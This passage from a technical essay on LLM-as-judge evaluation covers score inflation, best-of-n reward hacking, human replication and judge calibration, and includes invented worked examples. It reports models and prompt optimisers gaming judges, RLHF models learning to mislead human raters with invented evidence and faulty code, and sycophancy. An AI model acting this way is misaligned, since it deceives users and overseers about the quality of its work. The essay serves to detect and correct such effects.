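They also hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers who taught the humanities or had a degree in them. Three annotators rated each essay with the same rubric as the judge. Nobody rated two versions from the same sequence, so no annotator could favor an essay for improving on a version they had already rated. Another copy of the judge, the offline judge, rated each essay without seeing any earlier rounds.

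With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores started close to the human scores and then rose well above them. The human scores stalled and fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the grammar part of the rubric. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout.

The offline judge was also GPT-3.5 and used the same rubric, so the model's general preferences in essays do not explain the inflated scores, which depended on what the judge had seen. The gap was clear when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more history than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although 23 essays per setting could easily be too few to detect a modest one. Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and the author are vulnerable to the same shortcuts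 because they are the same model, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the offline judge was the same model too.

GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Its scores were still higher than the human ones, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

Both models are very old, and there seems to be no direct replication on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from somewhat different experiments. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had a small Qwen model judge its own answers to school mathematics problems, then trained it on those verdicts. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were actually correct stayed near 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead barely changed the judge's pass rate and raised accuracy by 3 points. This intervention changed the model's weights, so it could optimize against the judge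 much more strongly than five rounds of revision can.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly rewrite a program to improve a measured score. On one benchmark, 73.8% of the runs improved the score without improving performance on the real task, and on another 46.8% did. The agents were optimising a proxy measure of performance, not a judge's score, so this is only indirect evidence about language-model judges. Newer models can still raise a score without doing better work, but neither study shows how often this happens in ordinary self-revision.

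An offline judge, which is given only the final answer, is a simple precaution for anyone evaluating self-revision. In the essay experiment, limiting the judge to the final answer removed most of the inflation.

### Choosing the best of *n* answers

Best-of-n sampling generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, a scoring model's estimate of the answer's true value. This favours good answers, but it also favours answers that the scoring model overrates. Overrating every answer by the same amount doesn't change which answer is kept, because the ranking stays the same.

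To see how the two effects combine, rank all the answers a model might give to a prompt by proxy score, and let *u* be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The chance that all *n* sampled answers fall below *u* is *u*ⁿ. By the same step as for the 20 prompts, the position of the winner has density *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹. If answers at position *u* have an average true value of *r*(*u*), then

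true value of best-of-n = ∫ *r*(*u*) × *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*, from 0 to 1

As *n* grows, the result depends more on the top of the ranking. With *n* = 64, the winner comes from roughly the top 1% half the time.

Suppose the true value equals *u* for the lower 95% of answers, but the top 5% look impressive and are worth 0.3. A single random answer is then worth 0.47 on average. As the number of samples grows, the proxy score keeps rising, but the average true value is 0.68 for best-of-5, 0.56 for best-of-16 and 0.42 for best-of-32, which is worse than taking the first answer.

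Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analysed when this happens in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They assume that the scoring model is fixed, that no two answers have the same proxy score, and that the true value is bounded. They also assume that stronger selection always shifts the choice towards higher-scoring answers, in a precise sense that best-of-n satisfies. They find four possible curves, depending on how the true value changes at the two ends of the ranking.

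| True value near the lowest scores | True value near the highest scores | Effect of increasing *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Steady improvement |
| Rises with the score | Falls as the score rises | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls as the score rises | Rises with the score | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls as the score rises | Falls as the score rises | Decline from the start |

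Khalaf and colleagues state the result for any bounded true value, which is too broad. For example, if *r*(*u*) = 1.08*u* − 1.92*u*² + *u*³, the true value rises, falls and rises again along the ranking. The average true value of best-of-n is then 0.150 at *n* = 1, 0.160 at *n* = 2, 0.151 at *n* = 10 and 0.158 at *n* = 100, which matches none of the four curves. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the best-of-n curve can change direction no more often than *r*(*u*) does. The table therefore holds when *r*(*u*) changes direction at most once.

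They also show that the outcome depends on how often the scoring model makes extreme errors. If its errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the answer's quality, sampling more answers never lowers the average true value of the chosen answer. If extreme errors are common enough, the benefit eventually disappears because the highest scores mostly reflect error. If the scoring model's errors are largest on bad answers, even bell-shaped errors can make the chosen answer worse than a random one.

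Gui and colleagues then checked how often selection does harm in practice. They used 13 reward models (models trained to score answers) on five tasks with checkable answers, selecting from up to *n* = 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all of which involved writing code. In one of the six, which used Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest at *n* = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by *n* = 32. In three others, selection did harm at every *n* above 1.

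Harm therefore seems uncommon at these sizes, at least where answers are clearly right or wrong. Advice, style and candour can't be checked this way. A curve that is still rising at 32 may also fall later. Khalaf and colleagues found declines with much smaller models, but they treated another reward model's scores as the true value.

A developer can find a safe *n* by labelling a sample of answers. Gui and colleagues used half of their prompts to choose a limit on *n* and tested it on the other half. The limit improved accuracy by 9.2 points on average in the six bad combinations, compared with always using 32 answers.

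### A judge can agree overall and still choose badly

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference labels across many prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows why this can be a poor check for best-of-n. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. To measure how useful its choices were, Landesberg calculated

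recovered gain = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best answer − random choice)

using the average reference label for each. The recovered gain was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, when random picking would give about 25%.

Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge whose scores reflect this will have a high correlation even if it cannot rank the answers to any one prompt. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

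Ties made the problem worse. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about two-thirds of the time. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised the recovered gain from 21% to 61%, though some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed computing budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately.

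Landesberg repeated the main test with five judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The best judge recovered most of the gain, so the 21% is not a limit on judges in general. But the reference labels came from an earlier evaluation pipeline, and GPT-5.2 may agree with them partly because it resembles whatever produced them. The four answers also came from several models and prompts, whereas best-of-n usually samples one model. In a pilot with one model, the overall correlation was 0.70 but the recovered gain was only 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the 2.2% is very uncertain.

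If the judge that chose the answers also evaluates them, none of this is visible, because by its own scores it picked the best answer every time and recovered 100% of the possible gain. Afrin and Shihab prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) that a second judge with the same errors would not reveal the problem either.

### A prompt that learned the judge's vocabulary

An automatic prompt optimiser repeats the cycle of scoring and choosing many times, building each new prompt on the last winner. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such optimisers on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. In one case, the optimiser rewrote an agent's prompt so that the agent's explanations used vocabulary the judge favoured. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent was no more precise at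 finding defects.

The separate measure of precision exposed this. New test cases would not have, because the same vocabulary would have raised the judge's scores on those too. The result comes from a single run, but a change of 57 points is hard to attribute to chance.

The optimiser also adapted to mistakes in the reference labels. A data error had marked contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses, so the agent lost points for correctly flagging them. In response, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. As Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a bad instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, but developers can read the prompt and restore an earlier version.

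Judges can be over-tuned as well. Wahi revised a judge's prompt until its ratings of code matched 80% of the reference ratings on a small tuning subset. On the full suite of 54 code directories, it matched 51.9%, or 28. If the subset was part of the suite and contained 15 directories, the judge had matched 12 of those and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. (The paper also gives the subset's size as 10, which would make the second figure 45%.)

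Over-tuning may not fully explain this drop. Senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to imitate them had labelled the other 39, so the judge may have agreed less with those labels partly because they came from a different source. But 51.9% was the best of six rounds scored on the same 54 directories, so it may be slightly too high.

Tuning to a judge can still produce real improvements. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) selected prompts by having Llama-3.3-70B compare the resulting answers, without an answer key. They then tested the selected prompts on tasks with known correct answers. Their method was the most accurate of five on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On one set of logic puzzles, its accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 76.6% without added instructions.

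The method did worse where the judge was weak. On a geometry task, when two prompts led to different answers, the judge picked the correct one only slightly more often than chance. The prompt it selected was 11.4 points less accurate than one selected with the answer key. A stronger judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, found better prompts for that task. The method's overall advantage remained when judges from other model families re-scored the outputs.

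### Separate prompts and a held-out judge

The remedy is to test the intervention on fresh prompts and with a held-out judge, one that was not used to design, tune or select the intervention. Fresh prompts guard against scores that were high by luck, and the held-out judge guards against adaptation to the tuning judge. The evaluator sets both aside at the start and fixes the intervention before using either. The held-out judge should come from another model family, though errors that judges share across families will weaken the check.

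Suppose the invented team gives its candour prompt to an optimiser that uses the first judge. It then tests the original and optimised prompts on 2,000 fresh prompts, with these invented results:

| Win rate against the baseline | Original prompt | Optimised prompt | Gain from optimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning judge | 58% | 66% | 8 points |
| Held-out judge | 57% | 59% | 2 points |

The comparison needs both judges' scores for the original prompt as well as the optimised one, because one judge may score candour prompts higher than the other does. Optimising gained 6 points more with the tuning judge than with the held-out judge. Even if the four win rates were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 4.4 points, so the optimiser probably adapted to its judge. With 500 prompts the margin would be about 9 points, and the same result would be weak evidence.

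A gain can shrink under the held-out judge for reasons other than tuning or selection by the first judge. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts tuned to a lenient judge worked better with a strict judge than prompts tuned to a strict judge did with a lenient one. The estimates had no error margins, but they suggest that evaluations should report how strict each judge is. The held-out judge may also be unable to recognise candour, so it needs a positive control, such as scoring answers already known to be candid.

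The test set has to be large enough to be informative. On the largest suite of cases in Wahi's report, an optimised prompt improved the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain was only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite often changed the result by one case, though Wahi considers such a close match between the two gains unlikely to be a coincidence.

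The test set also has to stay separate from tuning. If the team revises its prompt after a disappointing test result and retests it on the same items, the test set has become part of the tuning. After 20 attempts, the best score can be inflated about as much as the best score from 20 useless prompts. A record of every version tried lets readers judge how much selection occurred. For a final claim, the team needs test items it has not used before.

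### Once the held-out judge is known

A held-out judge protects a single experiment better than it protects a whole field. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues this about search systems. Once developers know which judge a leaderboard uses, they can build it into their systems, for example to rank results or filter training data. The leaderboard then increasingly rewards systems for resembling the judge. Using several judges, varying their prompts or choosing different model families only delays this, because developers can build those in too.

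The essay objects to treating an old check of a judge as permanently valid. If people confirmed that a judge was accurate on last year's systems, that is little evidence that it is accurate on systems that have since adapted to it. The essay therefore proposes collecting fresh human judgments of the current systems in every round of evaluation. It does not object to using judges inside systems, and it reports that the resulting improvements often hold up when people assess them.

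Developers can also tune a model to human preferences, as Meta did with the Llama 4 version it entered on Chatbot Arena. Fresh human ratings will show when a model has adapted to a language-model judge, but they may not show when it has been tuned to please the kind of people doing the rating.

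## Do people prefer the changed answers, and is their preference enough?

The invented team's three judges all preferred the answers written with the candour prompt. The team now draws 200 of its 500 pairs at random and shows them to people, who prefer the changed answer on 100 pairs and the baseline answer on 100. In this check, called a human replication, people repeat the judges' comparison without knowing which answer is which. If people show no preference, as here, the judges were probably rewarding something that readers don't value. The model may still have improved, because people sometimes prefer the worse of two answers.

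### Designing the comparison

The raters should get the same saved answers and the same rubric as the judge. If the judge is asked which answer is better overall and the raters are asked which is more candid, their results could differ because of the question alone. Each rater should see the two answers in random order, with no sign of which system wrote them, and both should appear at the same time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users comparing two anonymous models tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, possibly because they took the wait as a sign of careful work.

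The same users preferred longer answers. An answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The Arena's style coefficients had already suggested that human voters share this preference with judges, so repeating a comparison with human raters doesn't remove the need to control for length.

Raters also shouldn't see the judge's verdict before giving their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations, and showed some of them a model's suggested labels first. The suggestions didn't save time, but people adopted so many of them that the overall distribution of labels changed. The model then scored significantly higher when graded against those labels than against labels people chose unaided. An evaluator who asks people to "check"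 a judge's verdicts will probably overestimate how often people agree with the judge.

The raters need a positive control. Jisun's volunteers failed theirs, so their verdicts on the steered answers were uninformative. Schroeder and colleagues built a check from items on which nearly all earlier annotators had agreed (at least 13 out of 15 for one set of conversations) and mixed two of them into each person's 20 items. People failed 11.6% of these checks. The same method works for pairs of answers if the evaluator decides in advance what to do with raters who fail.

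### How many pairs and how many raters

The number of pairs depends on the smallest preference worth detecting. The formula that gave 4,900 prompts for the sham comparison applies here too. For a true win rate *w*, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (*w* − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real preference at 80%, and 0.25 is the variance of one verdict when the two answers are about equally popular. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 195 pairs, and detecting a 55% preference takes about 780. The team's 200 pairs are therefore enough to test for the 60% preference measured with its first judge, but the team could easily miss a 55% preference.

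These numbers assume one verdict per pair and no ties. With *k* raters per pair, the variance shrinks as it does for a panel of judges, and the 0.25 becomes

0.25 × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

where *r* is the correlation between two raters' verdicts on the same pair. If *r* is 0.3, three raters per pair reduce the requirement for a 60% preference from 196 pairs to about 105. But that takes 315 verdicts instead of 196, so an evaluator who only wants the win rate should spend the money on more pairs.

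Extra raters are worth paying for when the evaluator also wants a trustworthy label for each pair, for example to find out where the judge goes wrong. In Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, trained raters scored one-sentence interpretations of interview excerpts, three raters to each. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single rater's scores was between 0.49 and 0.55. Averaging *k* raters, each with reliability *r*, raises it to

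*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For three raters, this gives the 0.74 to 0.78 that the study reports.

A majority vote gives each pair a single label, but it exaggerates the win rate. If every rater independently prefers the changed answer 60% of the time, the majority of three will prefer it 65% of the time. The average share of votes for the changed answer is fairer to compare with a single judge's win rate.

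The number of raters also matters. If two people rate all 200 pairs, the result describes only their tastes, however narrow the interval is. Spreading the work over 20 or more raters, and calculating the interval to allow for differences between raters as well as between pairs, gives a better estimate of what other readers would prefer.

### How closely judges match people

Once people have labelled the pairs, the evaluator can measure how often the judge agreed with them, using Cohen's kappa to correct for chance:

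*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Suppose a judge and a group of people agree on 85% of items. If they choose between two answers and each picks the first answer half the time, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.70. If they instead label answers as safe or unsafe and each labels 90% safe, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.17.

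A judge's kappa on a public benchmark may not carry over to a team's own prompts. Norman and colleagues found kappas of 0.376 to 0.511 for 21 judges on MT-Bench, and of 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

A judge can give consistent scores that differ widely from people's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two small, locally run judges scored each answer three times. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same score all three times on 92.3% of the answers, and Llama-3-8B did so on 97.3%. But the correlation with the average human score was only 0.34 for Qwen and 0.275 for Llama. Both also scored answers higher than people did, Qwen by about 10 points on average and Llama by 23. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly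 with each other (0.53) than with the human average.

This is an unfavourable test for judges. Both judges are small, old models, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is much weaker than any model a team would now deploy. The average correlation between any two of the nine people's scores was also 0.967, far higher than raters of open-ended answers normally achieve. The judges did much better on factual questions (0.59 and 0.68) than on reasoning or writing, where no correlation exceeded 0.16.

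Larger and newer judges still differ from specialists. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and three frontier models compared the same anonymous answers to clinicians' questions. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which tool was best, but not on how the rest ranked. The rank correlation with the specialists' rankings averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers notably high. The models also reported larger differences between the tools than the specialists did, so a team relying on them could identify the best tool but overstate its lead.

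Han and colleagues saw a similar pattern with five models and one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge and the human raters put the same two models at the bottom but ordered the other three differently. The judge tended to mark down interpretations that went beyond the speaker's literal words, including one that people had rated 4.89 out of 5. Han and colleagues recommend using a judge to eliminate weak models and leaving the finer choices to people. Five models are too few to establish the pattern, but the finding is consistent with the clinical result.

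Evidence on uncertainty is the closest to what the invented team is measuring. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) asked whether models responded appropriately when a medical question omitted something important. The stricter clinician approved of 52% of the 50 answers, and four judges had approval rates 14 to 32 percentage points higher. If judges are this lenient about expressions of doubt, they could approve of a candour prompt that produces the right phrases in the wrong places.

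### When people disagree with each other

A judge's agreement with people means little unless we know how often people agree with each other. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. A judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. Ten pairs are too few to show that the judge was better than an expert, but 68% agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is bad.

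How an evaluator combines the experts' opinions can matter just as much. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies that compared judges with experts. It also describes one judge for which the same verdicts agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

People who see an item the same way sometimes rate it differently. Suppose one answer is brief, the other is thorough, and everyone considers either preference reasonable. If forced to choose, most people might pick the brief one while the judge picks the thorough one. An agreement score would count this as a mistake by the judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters to mark every rating they would consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and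 nine commercial models, judges selected for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by the paper's method.

People can also have lasting differences in taste. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared those rankings with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which update after each vote, and 0.04 with a Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

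Some of that difference must be noise. The average user submitted about 59 queries, spread over about 20 models, so each model appeared only about six times. A ranking based on six comparisons per model would often disagree with a second ranking from the same user, and the study gives no estimate of how much. Tastes alone also seem unlikely to produce 0.43 with one method and 0.04 with the other, since both used the same votes. The topics and style of a user's queries helped to predict that user's ratings, which is some evidence of real differences, but the figure of 0.04 greatly overstates what the data can show.

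A 50% win rate can come from readers who have no preference or from readers who have strong but opposing preferences. Three votes on each of the invented team's 200 pairs make 600 votes, or 30 from each of 20 raters. If nobody had a preference, each rater's share of votes for the changed answers would vary around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If half the raters preferred the changed answers 70% of the time and the other half only 30%, the standard deviation would be about 22 points. With a split like that, the team might offer candour as a setting.

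### When people approve of worse answers

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for sycophancy. Before launch, it had tested the update on a small number of users, whose ratings and choices suggested that they liked it. The automatic evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations that decided the launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

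*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that help explain why the users' reactions were a poor guide. In the first, 804 people read advice about a dispute in which other readers had found the person asking to be in the wrong. In the second, another 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds. In both, some participants got a sycophantic model that took their side and the rest got one that did not. People rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. They also became surer that they were right, by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

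The participants judged the advice from the position of the person it flattered. Outside readers, who had originally found that person at fault, have less reason to enjoy the flattery. Users are the right people to ask whether they will like a candid assistant, but people with no stake in the dispute may be better judges of whether the assistant's criticism is fair.

People can also approve of wrong answers because the mistakes are hard to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a second model predicts people will approve of. They then paid people to judge whether answers from before and after training were correct, without telling them which were which, and paid more for correct judgments. Thirty-five experienced readers checked answers to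 questions about a long passage, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students checked solutions to programming problems, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
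|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters took their time, using the full three minutes on the passage questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's answers to the programming problems than on the original's. The trained models had become better at supporting wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and at writing faulty programs that passed the few simple tests a student was likely to try.

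However, the training had serious flaws. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When the critics fixed these problems and switched to a newer model in one of the three settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

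The critique weakens the claim that ordinary feedback training teaches models to mislead, but the critics don't dispute that optimising for approval can have this effect. They also didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, so its result still stands. Careful, paid raters who didn't know which answer was which accepted many more wrong answers when the arguments were more persuasive.

Both the GPT-4o update and the 2024 experiment changed the models' weights, so neither shows how often a system prompt or a steering vector would cause the same problem. The lesson about measurement still applies, because readers see only the finished answer and will respond to flattery or invented evidence in the same way whether it comes from training or from a prompt. A developer who tries many prompts and keeps the one people like best is also optimising for approval, though much less strongly than training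 does.

### Raters who use language models

A human replication is only useful if the verdicts come from humans. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from online workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The paper cites earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of workers use these models for writing tasks. Nine respondents admitted to using generative AI for parts of the survey.

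Choosing the better of two answers takes less effort than writing one, so fewer raters may delegate it to an LLM, although the temptation grows when the answers are long. Delegation is also harder to detect when raters only choose between answers. The most common clues in the survey were a recognisable writing style and unusually fast work, and a choice reveals no writing style. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) similarly notes that LLM detectors need more text than a simple label provides.

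If a fraction *c* of the raters copy a judge's verdicts, the observed win rate is

(1 − *c*) × people's win rate + *c* × judge's win rate

With *c* = 0.3, a true human win rate of 50% and a judge's win rate of 60%, the reported human win rate would be 53%. The contamination moves the human result towards the judge's, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. The invented team's true result could therefore be worse than it appears. If 30% of its raters had copied a judge that prefers the changed answers 60% of the time, the others would have preferred them only about 46% of the time.

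Asking raters for a one-sentence reason gives the evaluator some text to inspect, and recording the time they spend on each pair shows who clicked through fastest. Many researchers in the survey had warned workers not to use language models or had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues caution that a warning can also give workers the idea of using one. The evaluator could also include a few pairs on which several judges are known to make the same mistake, since a rater who copies a judge will tend to repeat it. For a small study, it is safest to have people the team knows rate the pairs under supervision.

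### Which raters for which question

Lay raters are enough when the claim is about the reader's own experience and everything relevant is visible in the answer. If a prompt is supposed to make explanations clearer to beginners, beginners are the right people to ask. Lay raters' preference is weaker evidence when the answer's quality depends on something they can't see.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared experts', lay people's and judges' ratings of how far emotional support replies soothed the person, reframed the problem or endorsed the person's view. The figures below are weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near agreement, except in the second row, which uses a related reliability measure.

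| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One lay rater with another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Average lay rating with average expert rating | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max with average expert rating | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The judge agreed with the experts more closely than the lay raters did, so replacing it with untrained people would have moved the scores further from expert opinion. Repeating an evaluation with human raters can therefore make it worse if the raters lack the right expertise. Even the experts agreed with each other only moderately about endorsement, the quality closest to sycophancy, so a team should hire at least two experts and report how often they differ.

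When an answer contains a checkable fact, checking it is better than asking people's opinion. The 2024 experiment needed an answer key for the passage questions and thorough tests for the programs to show that people were accepting wrong answers. Preference also can't measure an effect that appears later. Cheng and colleagues had to ask participants what they intended to do about their conflict, because their ratings of the advice would have suggested the opposite effect.

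The invented team's raters chose the better answer on 18 of 20 control pairs, so inattention probably doesn't explain their even split between the new and old answers. They preferred the new answer in 100 of 200 comparisons, which gives a 95% interval of about 43% to 57%. This excludes the first judge's 60%, so the team can no longer say that people prefer the new answers as strongly as that judge did, though a small preference in either direction is still possible.

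The team still doesn't know whether the answers are more candid. Readers may have noticed the extra candour and disliked it about as often as they liked it. To find out, the team could write prompts in which the user makes a claim known to be true or false, and have raters with the answer key record whether the assistant corrects the false claims and accepts the true ones. If the candour prompt makes the assistant correct more false claims without disputing more true ones, it has made the assistant more candid on those prompts, and the 50% win rate suggests that readers don't mind on balance.

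## Can a small set of human labels correct the judge's score?

The hypothetical team's first judge preferred the changed answers on 60% of pairs, while people preferred them on 50%. If people label some of the pairs the judge scored, the team can measure the judge's errors on those pairs and use them to adjust its score on the rest. The calculation is short, but it treats people's preferences as correct, which they sometimes aren't.

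The pairs that have both a human verdict and a judge verdict form a calibration set. The formulas are simplest when this set is separate from the pairs being scored, so this example assumes that the 200 human-labelled pairs came from new prompts of the same kind, not from the original 500. People again prefer the changed answer on 100 pairs and the baseline answer on the other 100. The judge agrees with them on 80 of the pairs where they preferred the changed answer and on 60 of the pairs where they preferred the baseline.

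### How 50% becomes 60%

The judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is how often it picks the changed answer when people do, here 80/100 = 0.8. Its specificity, *q*₀, is how often it picks the baseline answer when people do, here 60/100 = 0.6. If people prefer the changed answer on a share *θ* of all pairs, the judge's win rate will be

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

The first term counts the changed answers that both people and the judge prefer, and the second counts those that the judge prefers and people don't. With *θ* = 0.5, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so this judge's score is 60% when people have no overall preference.

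The same equation can be written as

*p* = (1 − *q*₀) + *J* × *θ*, where *J* = *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1

*J* is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's preferences. The team's judge has a *J* of 0.4, so if people's preference for the changed answers rose by 10 points, the judge's win rate would rise by only 4. This judge overstates true win rates below 67% and understates those above it.

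Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For the team, this is (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%.

The judge's overall agreement with people would not have revealed its 10-point bias. The judge agreed with them on 140 of the 200 pairs. Of its 60 mistakes, 40 favoured the changed answers and 20 went against them, a net 20 mistakes in 200, which is the 10-point bias. If the mistakes had split 30 to 30, the agreement would still have been 70%, but the bias would have been zero. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with an agreement rate of *r* can be wrong about the average by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. Even 85% agreement, the figure that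 helped make GPT-4 popular as a judge, allows an error of up to 15 points.

Suppose the team had skipped the labelling and used error rates from other comparisons, on which the same judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75 each. The correction would then give (0.6 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 70%. On those comparisons the judge erred equally in both directions, but on the team's own pairs it favoured the changed answers, perhaps because they are 80 words longer.

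### The cost in precision

The corrected figure inherits the uncertainty of the judge's 500 verdicts and of both error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²

where *n* is the number of pairs the judge scored, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of labelled pairs on which people preferred the changed and the baseline answer. For the team, this is (0.00048 + 0.00060 + 0.00040) / 0.16 = 0.00925. The standard error is 9.6 points and the 95% interval extends about 19 points to each side. Most of that width comes from dividing by *J*², which multiplies the variance by more than six.

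From the 200 human labels alone, the team would estimate that people prefer the changed answers 50% of the time, plus or minus 7 points. If the team used those labels only to correct the judge, its estimate would be almost three times less precise, because the Rogan–Gladen formula does not directly use the preference rate in the human labels.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human average and uses the judge to refine it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, describe the version most often applied to judges:

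estimate = human average + *λ* × (judge's average on unlabelled pairs − judge's average on labelled pairs)

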